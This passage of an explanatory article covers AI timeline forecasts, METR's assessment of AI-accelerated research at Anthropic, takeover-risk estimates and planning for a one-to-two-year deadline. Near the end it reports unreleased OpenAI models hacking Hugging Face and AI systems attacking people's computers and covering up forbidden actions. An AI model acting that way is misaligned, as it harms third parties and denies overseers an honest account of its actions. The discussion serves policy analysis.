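# Short-term and long-term thinking in AI policy, and what changes when forecasts shrink to a year or two

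## What "short-term" and "long-term" mean in arguments about AI

AI policy is the set of laws, standards, company rules and research programmes that people use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. People who work on it disagree about how far ahead to plan. Some deal with harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions in courts and workplaces. Others prepare for far more capable systems, which they may expect within a year or two or not for decades. The time frame they choose affects most other decisions, including which topics researchers study and what kinds of law a government has time to pass.

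An "AI timeline" is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated milestone. In November 2026 several prominent forecasters moved their central estimate for AI that can take over AI research to 2027, which turned an argument about the distant future into one about next year's decisions. The words "short-term" and "long-term" come from an older debate, and each has at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of the same two words

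The terms most often refer to when an AI system will first have a given capability, such as running a research project from start to finish without human help. People outside the laboratory may not feel the effects until much later. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord compared a new superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything) to an exceptionally bright university graduate. Ord thought the AI could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job.

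How long the consequences last is separate from when the event happens. A bank can reverse a wrongful loan refusal within weeks, while a country that loses control of its government may never regain it. Either could happen tomorrow or in 2050.

The remaining meaning concerns the planner rather than AI. It refers to a project's payback time, which is how long the project takes to have its effect. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts the payback time of a book at about five years, counting the planning, the contract, the writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for the book to have an impact. Ord also lists founding a research field, finishing a PhD and rising through a large government department as things that take years to have an effect. People tend to call all of this "long-term work", even when it is meant to prepare for something they expect soon.

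Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. This risk is short-term in its timing but long-term in its consequences. "It would be hard for humanity to recover" heads Christiano's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. The risk also involves the very advanced systems that researchers used to classify under "long-term issues", yet the remedy has to work within months. Christiano wants the companies to pause further work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Either label would mislead officials, who would reasonably conclude that a "long-term risk" can wait and might think a "short-term risk" meant data privacy.

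### How researchers came to sort themselves by the labels

The division predates current AI technology. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces one side of it to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion". When the early predictions failed, most of the field turned to narrow, practical systems and came to see talk of human-level machines as bad for its reputation. Baum calls the two resulting factions futurists and presentists.

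They had little reason to quarrel until the 2010s, when deep learning began to produce systems that worked. This made near-term applications important and distant projections more plausible. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a sober book about the danger of machines that are more intelligent than people, which brought the futurists money and public attention. In the backlash that followed, Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in The New York Times in 2016 that this "hand-wringing" was a distraction from discrimination that developers were already building into machine-learning systems. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Many speakers at a series of White House-sponsored events in 2016 asked for attention to short-term concerns. One group of researchers went on to study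 bias, surveillance and labour, while another studied systems that did not yet exist.

According to Baum, many futurists start from a principle of equality. If all lives count the same, future lives count too, and there may be a great many of them. Opposition to racial bias rests on the same principle. So two people can agree that everyone matters equally and still disagree about whether to spend their careers on biased sentencing software.

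In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described "two seemingly separate communities" and thought it was a mistake to see them as disconnected. Both they and Baum proposed ways to bring the camps together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies the gap through co-authorship networks, on the reasoning that writing a paper with someone shows fuller engagement with their agenda than citing them does.

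### Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions

The most careful attempt to replace the two labels is *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Carina Prunkl, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge. They found that the definitions in use did not match, sometimes within a single text. A 2017 guide to AI policy careers by Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that each label stood for a loose cluster of properties, and they distinguished four dimensions. The table shows where two concerns fall on each: racial bias in the software American courts use to assess offenders, which was one of Crawford's examples, and the AI takeover that Christiano fears.

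| Dimension | The range | Bias in sentencing software | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | From current AI systems to much more advanced ones | Current systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | From immediate effects to effects far in the future | Immediate for the defendant, with possible effects on inequality for decades | Immediate, and then permanent |
| Certainty | From well-understood problems to speculative ones | Fairly certain; journalists have investigated cases | Speculative; experts can offer only probabilities |
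| Extremity | From harms of any scale to only the very largest | Grave for the people sentenced, small beside a global catastrophe | As large as a harm can be |

All four are matters of degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone particularly wanted to separate capabilities from impacts, because the labels "short-term" and "long-term" leave no obvious place for the distant consequences of present-day systems. They ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could harden into irreversible inequality, and how data-hungry applications will eventually affect privacy norms. Their chart, with capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other, placed the AI Now Institute under current systems and immediate effects. It showed Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI working on long-lasting effects across the whole range of capabilities. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own research among the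 medium- and long-term effects of fairly near capabilities, an area they thought others had neglected. They also argued for studying the medium term, meaning what particular sectors might look like in five to ten years.

Certainty and extremity are more like motives. People who want to prevent the largest possible harms usually have to accept some speculation, because well-understood problems tend to be smaller. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect this tension is a central cause of the divide. Moral views also matter. Someone who believes the worst-off come first will probably work on fairness regardless of the forecasts. Beliefs about the pace of progress matter too, since slow progress would leave time to solve today's problems first.

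People can argue about when advanced AI will arrive when their real disagreement is about something else. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never relied on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance.

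Prunkl and Whittlestone describe the capabilities dimension as a kind of time horizon. In 2020 it was natural to equate "more advanced" with "later", but if the forecasts for 2027 are roughly right, a system at the far end of that dimension could be only a year away. Their list also omits how long a project takes to produce benefits, which determines whether it is worth starting.

### How "short" came to mean something else

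The time spans these terms refer to have also shrunk. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, titled an April 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, Toner (2025) recalls, people with "short timelines" were those who saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. They argued that work should begin on safety research, international agreement on dangerous systems and better security at AI companies, because these might take decades to put in place. Their opponents saw no sign of such AI in the next 30 years and preferred to deal with bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner thinks this debate made perfect sense at the time. Even a modest claim needed a long defence, and one 2016 post used 8,500 words to justify a more than 10% chance of such AI by 2036.

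By 2025, many of the people known for long timelines were predicting 10 or 20 years. Ord's example in the Forethought essay is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045, meaning he thought it as likely as not to happen by then. If a timeline of 10 to 20 years was a good reason to start preparing in 2016, it is still a good reason, and it now applies to people who call themselves sceptics.

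The meaning of these words has since shifted again. In November 2026 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström borrowed Toner's phrase for his post *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), where he writes that transformative change may well come "within months rather than years". Saying that somebody has "short timelines" therefore conveys little unless we know when they said so.

### Time until what?

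It also conveys little without a milestone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things that a timeline can run to:

- the development of an AI system with particular capabilities
- some particular impact in the physical world
- the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer in practice change the outcome
- the time when AI has taken over AI research and development, with humans functionally out of the loop
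- a visible takeover, with AIs clearly in charge
- the death of every human being

The item about capabilities covers several thresholds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses three. The lowest is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, or SAR. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold at the point where the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world working without AI. The same update places Top-Expert-Dominating AI above SAR and describes it as better than the top human experts at virtually every task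 and able to automate all white-collar work. Ord prefers to ask about transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Forecasters focus so much on the SAR because of recursive self-improvement. Human researchers, with growing help from AI, now produce each new generation of models. Once AI systems can do that research themselves, each generation can help build a better one, which then does the research faster still. Mowshowitz points out that nobody will be able to name the minute when this starts, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest. Because of this feedback, Mowshowitz expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI to follow a SAR quickly. If that is correct, the date when a few companies' research departments reach a SAR matters a great deal to everybody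 else.

Because forecasters use so many milestones, two people can quote different years and disagree less than they seem to. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), both gave odds for the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave it around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that society needs a plan at either figure. Christiano likewise gave separate odds for what AI could do and what it will do. He gave a 10% chance of a takeover, and told Patel that on the current path there was a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

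The most consequential mismatch may be between when AI gains a capability and when that capability changes the world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full breadth of human abilities) very soon but great change in the physical world only much later. Cotra adds that people who give the very shortest dates for AGI are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it. So two forecasters may both say "AGI in 2028" but disagree about whether AI that can do all of science's intellectual work would bring centuries of technical progress within months or just keep research going at its old pace.

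Sometimes the difference is only in how people summarise their uncertainty. According to the Forethought essay, before the November revisions Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, while his median was 2030. He could fairly have given either year as his forecast.

Forecasts also come with conditions, which people often omit when repeating them. Lifland and colleagues forecast the SAR for 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow it could forecast 2032 and still agree with them on every technical question.

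## How the shortest forecasts came down to one or two years

The AI Futures Project made 2027 a famous date in April 2025, when it published the scenario *AI 2027*. It later pushed its forecasts several years later, moved them partly back toward the original date, and returned to 2027 on November 10, 2026. Much of this movement came from changes to one estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research on its own.

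### From *AI 2027* to August 2026

In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. If their goals conflict with human interests, they may move against people as early as 2030, once they have automated enough of the economy to survive alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post that accompanied the launch. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been a hassle. The team's model put a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2028, but co-author Eli Lifland suspected that the model contained unnoticed mistakes and kept his own median at 2030.

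The team replaced that model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, in large part because the team now expected less help from AI before full automation.

The team also graded its scenario against events. It first found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to 75%. In August 2026 it put the figure between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some predictions had failed. In the scenario, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, but the team saw no sign of this. The team had also expected AI to be much more prominent in public opinion than surveys showed.

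The April 2026 update still used "time horizons" to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. These come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a task can be before a given model fails half the time. The forecasters saw two problems with this measure. Nobody knew which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. The forecasters also disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upward, and small differences in that assumption changed the forecast date a lot.

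In August they gave most weight to "coding uplift" instead, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

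The starting figure was uncertain. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had surveyed its staff in April and got an average of 4, while an experiment by METR had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Overall, the August dates were only slightly earlier than April's. Lifland and colleagues recall that Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the speed-up that they would infer from METR's findings three months later had less than a 4% chance.

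### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published those findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the set-up. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to make a model), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

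Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. During the same weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The evidence they made public comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

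The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for that gap: either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

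METR then looked for the cause of the speed-up and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff rated themselves about 12 times faster at their own work with the best internal model.

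Anthropic's own figures were already close to METR's. In August the company wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, with the caveat that the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might well have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

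### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

To get from METR's findings to a forecast, the AI Futures Project first had to separate AI's contribution from everything else. A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that excess, then:

AI-driven pace = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The result depends heavily on its inputs, and the 80% is a guess. The same calculation gives about 1.3 with METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, and about 1.1 and 2.5 with the extremes of 1.1 and 2.9.

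Lifland and colleagues estimated that a speed-up of 1.7 put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the August grading, by contrast, AI's help with research had lagged further behind the scenario than most other measures.

A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress also implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, set out the reasoning for a doubled pace in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, all the extra speed must come from better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the old growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

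But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, using a standard economic formula in which research output rises with the square root of each. With the same compute for experiments, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra's estimate is roughly 10, "very uncertain" but close to the staff's own 12. This is as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day. If that help keeps growing with each new model, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

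Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of estimating a date for the SAR. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | Progress keeps its recent pace, with no further boost from automation | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Research tasks keep shifting to AI as they have recently | Late 2027 |
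| Uplift per point on the capability index | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the one before | July or December 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | Steady exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered | Only simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

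After weighing these results, all the forecasters thought the SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Because of the SAR forecast, they called for an urgent pause or slowdown.

The methods agree more closely than independent methods would, because nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on data from inside Anthropic. An error in how one company measures itself would therefore shift most of the dates together. The February 2027 result calls for particular caution. The forecasters reached it by discarding every simulated history that did not match METR's finding, which left a small remainder that their model had rated very unlikely. This could mean that AI is progressing unusually fast or that the model is wrong. When the forecasters also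 required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They had several ideas about why the model had failed to predict the speed-up but reached no firm conclusion, and they published quickly, with a warning that the modelling might contain errors.

Others reached similar dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

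### Why the trend might not hold

Outsiders cannot check most of the case because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to keep confidential information from helping rival developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. This is plausible, since METR settled on a factor of two after seeing both, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

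The redactions matter most on the subject of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding. Compute for experiments is the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. In Cotra's formula, more labour can always make up for scarce compute, at a falling rate of return. If most important experiments need a fixed amount of compute, labour can replace compute only up to a point, and a tenfold gain in labour would achieve little. Lifland had already suspected in August that a shortage of training data would push the dates back somewhat.

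Part of the acceleration may also have been a one-time jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in spring 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above it. That pattern suggests one unusually strong model more than a general speedup. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone allow this reading, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Much of the acceleration would remain under that reading, and with AI's share still at 80%, the AI-driven pace would be about 1.5 times the old one.

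Progress has sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Combined figures can also mislead. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) showed that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company sped up.

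### METR's results of November 20

The study of Anthropic mostly concerned tasks with clear answers. Two weeks later, METR published tests of public models that went somewhat beyond such tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and the best now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

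If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year. If that continued, models would handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. When the AI Futures Project used time horizons as its main gauge, it could not settle whether a model that handles tasks that long would be an Automated Coder.

Models did worse on work that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for the SAR, because a company that relied only on AI researchers would need them to choose what to work on. Developers train models largely by reinforcement learning, which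 rewards successful attempts, and it is hard to reward good choices of research direction when nobody can tell for months whether they were good. Kinniment and colleagues found some improvement on tasks that are hard to score, however, so the weakness may be temporary.

The time-horizon trend has stood up fairly well to scrutiny. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

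Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some past progress look less impressive, but it matters less for the current trend because time horizons are now well above 30 minutes.

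Predictions that the trend would slow have not come true so far. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, measured growth of about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their compute, but would have to slow down once that share was large. In November, growth was still about tenfold a year.

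Cotra's forecasts show how hard the trend is to read, even over a few months. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon at year-end would be 24 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought the forecasts for software were already far too conservative, because a new Claude model had reached about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

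### Forecasters who did not move, and those who expect later dates

Some people hardly changed their forecasts in November because they had already expected something like this. Mowshowitz changed his only slightly and was surprised that so many others were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project had drawn on, had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report, in its documentation for a new model.

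Paul Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year, which is near the bottom of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for automating white-collar work. Superintelligence is harder to achieve, so the two forecasts might be even closer if they covered the same milestone. Both leave a large chance that their milestone won't be reached by the end of 2027.

Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is as late as 2040, and Toby Ord prefers to spread the probability over decades. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the poor results on open-ended tasks were unsurprising, and that a fuller picture would take much more work.

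The most direct criticism of the extrapolations came on November 21. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared them with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI at work inside their own companies. The comparison used the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Those from the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 114 times longer than Google's.

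A gap like that does not by itself refute a forecast for 2027. If models were far worse at messy work than at benchmarks but improving at the same rate on both, the forecast dates would slip by a fixed amount. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, because performance on real work grew much more slowly than the charts implied. If that continues, the delay will grow every month, and forecasters who rely on benchmarks will keep predicting dates that are too early.

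## The case for planning around the next one to two years

The forecasts for 2027 may well be wrong, but they could still be likely enough to change what people should work on. A five-year project cannot help if the decisive events happen next year. Jurkovic (2026) applied this reasoning to people who work on AI safety in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, posted eight days after METR published its findings on Anthropic. Jurkovic argues that most people in non-technical AI safety roles should probably change what they are doing.

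### From a date to a deadline

Assuming nobody deliberately slows development, Jurkovic expects AI to take over much of AI research during 2027 and puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. The companies do not yet know how to make such systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment). The leading company might still work this out during an intelligence explosion. But Jurkovic thinks that in a substantial share of the cases where it fails, the world avoids catastrophe only if a pause or a drastic slowdown begins within 6 to 12 months. In those cases, anything that takes effect after about November 2027 is too late.

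This deadline is stricter than a median of early 2028 seems to require because half of the probability lies before the median, and because a brake has to work before AI takes over the research, which would happen some time before superintelligence. Delay also matters more as the pace rises. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the pace of AI progress doubles within six months, then again in three months, then again in six weeks. On that extrapolation, a law that took nine months to pass would come into force after the pace had doubled twice.

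The argument works even if 2027 is not the most likely date. Häggström also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research and thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. Shlegeris thinks it would then probably take over. Someone who accepts those odds but has no project that could help within a year is ignoring the one in three scenario that leaves the least time to prepare.

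The planning method is to fix the deadline, estimate how long each project would take to produce benefits, and drop every project that would take too long. Jurkovic had already recommended a gentler version in 2024, when the deadline was three years away. It advised people to plan year by year and, if they were doing one thing in order to do another later, to try the later thing immediately. Bets on later dates were worth less but not worthless. Jurkovic also advised researchers outside the companies to multiply the importance of a topic by the chance that somebody inside would use the result. A rough test was whether a company's staff would share it on their internal chat.

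The shorter deadline also changed whom Jurkovic wanted to persuade. The 2024 advice assumed that the US government would take near-total control of the leading companies in late 2026, so it mattered that officials had good plans ready and knew whom to ask. In 2026, Jurkovic recommends three kinds of advocacy:

- pressing the companies to pause or slow down sharply without waiting for any government
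- lobbying California for a law or an executive order that would make them do so
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, but only if a major incident in the next six months gives them a reason to act

The incident would have to be about ten times as severe as the one in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some lawmakers also think government moves too slowly. In September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), a group of state legislators from New York, Illinois and California, asked the leading companies to set up a safety framework immediately, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments were acting. They did not intend the framework to replace legislation.

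### Five activities put through the filter

A doctorate is the clearest example of a plan that takes too long for this timeline. Someone who starts one in order to be hired by an AI company later would do better to apply now. Particular results from the research might still be worth pursuing if they were ready within months and a company had a use for them.

Building a new student movement would also take too long. Sneha Revanur founded the advocacy group Encode at 15, and it has since helped to pass AI safety laws in California and New York. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on their careers, estimates that this work took about six years. An existing group, however, can change its campaign in a week. Gates (2026) accepts in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the chance to slow AI will probably be short and that grassroots work takes time, and concludes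 that existing groups need more money within weeks. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that the public as a whole could probably have a larger effect than the AI companies. In Wiblin's view, large majorities already want more caution but do not yet treat it as extremely important. A year may be enough for a campaign that only has to make people care more about something they already believe.

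Federal bills look doubtful. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious ones, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One is still a discussion draft. Even if Congress passed a bill by the summer of 2027, officials would have to hire staff and design tests before they could block a model. The executive branch can move faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave the leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

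Embedded outside assessments, such as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, fit easily within a one-to-two-year plan. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts five days after METR published its findings. Jurkovic recommends such assessments to outside technical researchers for this reason. The researchers could investigate incidents and hidden capabilities, or measure how much research the companies have automated and how they divide their computing power. Anyone enforcing a pause would need those measurements. Jurkovic asks company employees to give the assessors all the access and time they need. The assessments depend on that goodwill, and they change what people believe without making any system safer.

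A company can improve its defences within a year. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding weaknesses in its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, after less than eight months and ahead of its January 2027 target. Keeping a foreign government from stealing a model is much harder. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Anthropic's success with one safeguard does not show that a year is enough to stop a state.

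Whether work passes the filter therefore depends as much on a person's starting point as on the type of work. Someone who already runs a campaign or works at a company can do things that a newcomer no longer has time for, so the advice is much less useful to a student than to a senior employee.

### From imagined systems to ones already at work

A short deadline also changes which AI systems people study. When superintelligence seemed decades away, safety researchers had to reason about machines that nobody had built. If it could come in 2027, they can study the systems that would help to build it, because those are already in use or in testing. In 2024 Jurkovic listed questions about a company's own operations that somebody would have to answer once AI agents did most of the research. Two of them were whether the research plan given to the agents was any good, and whether the company used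 0.1% or 25% of its computing power for safety.

The most important systems may be ones the public has never used. A company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is good enough, and outsiders see it only if the company releases it. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that unreleased OpenAI models carried out the Hugging Face attack during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI discovered only after the attack that models in training had had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board.

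Safety rules that apply only when an AI model is released can miss harm from unreleased models. The MONITOR Act, one of the three federal bills, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Approval at that point would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. It would also do little about a model that a company used only to speed up its own research, the use that matters most to people who expect an intelligence explosion.

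Companies have begun to publish more about how their AI systems behave before release. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on Claude's unintended behavior during tests and in the company's internal use. Systems already in public use are also a concern. Lindsey (2026) acknowledges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

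### What Anthropic's interpretability team gave up

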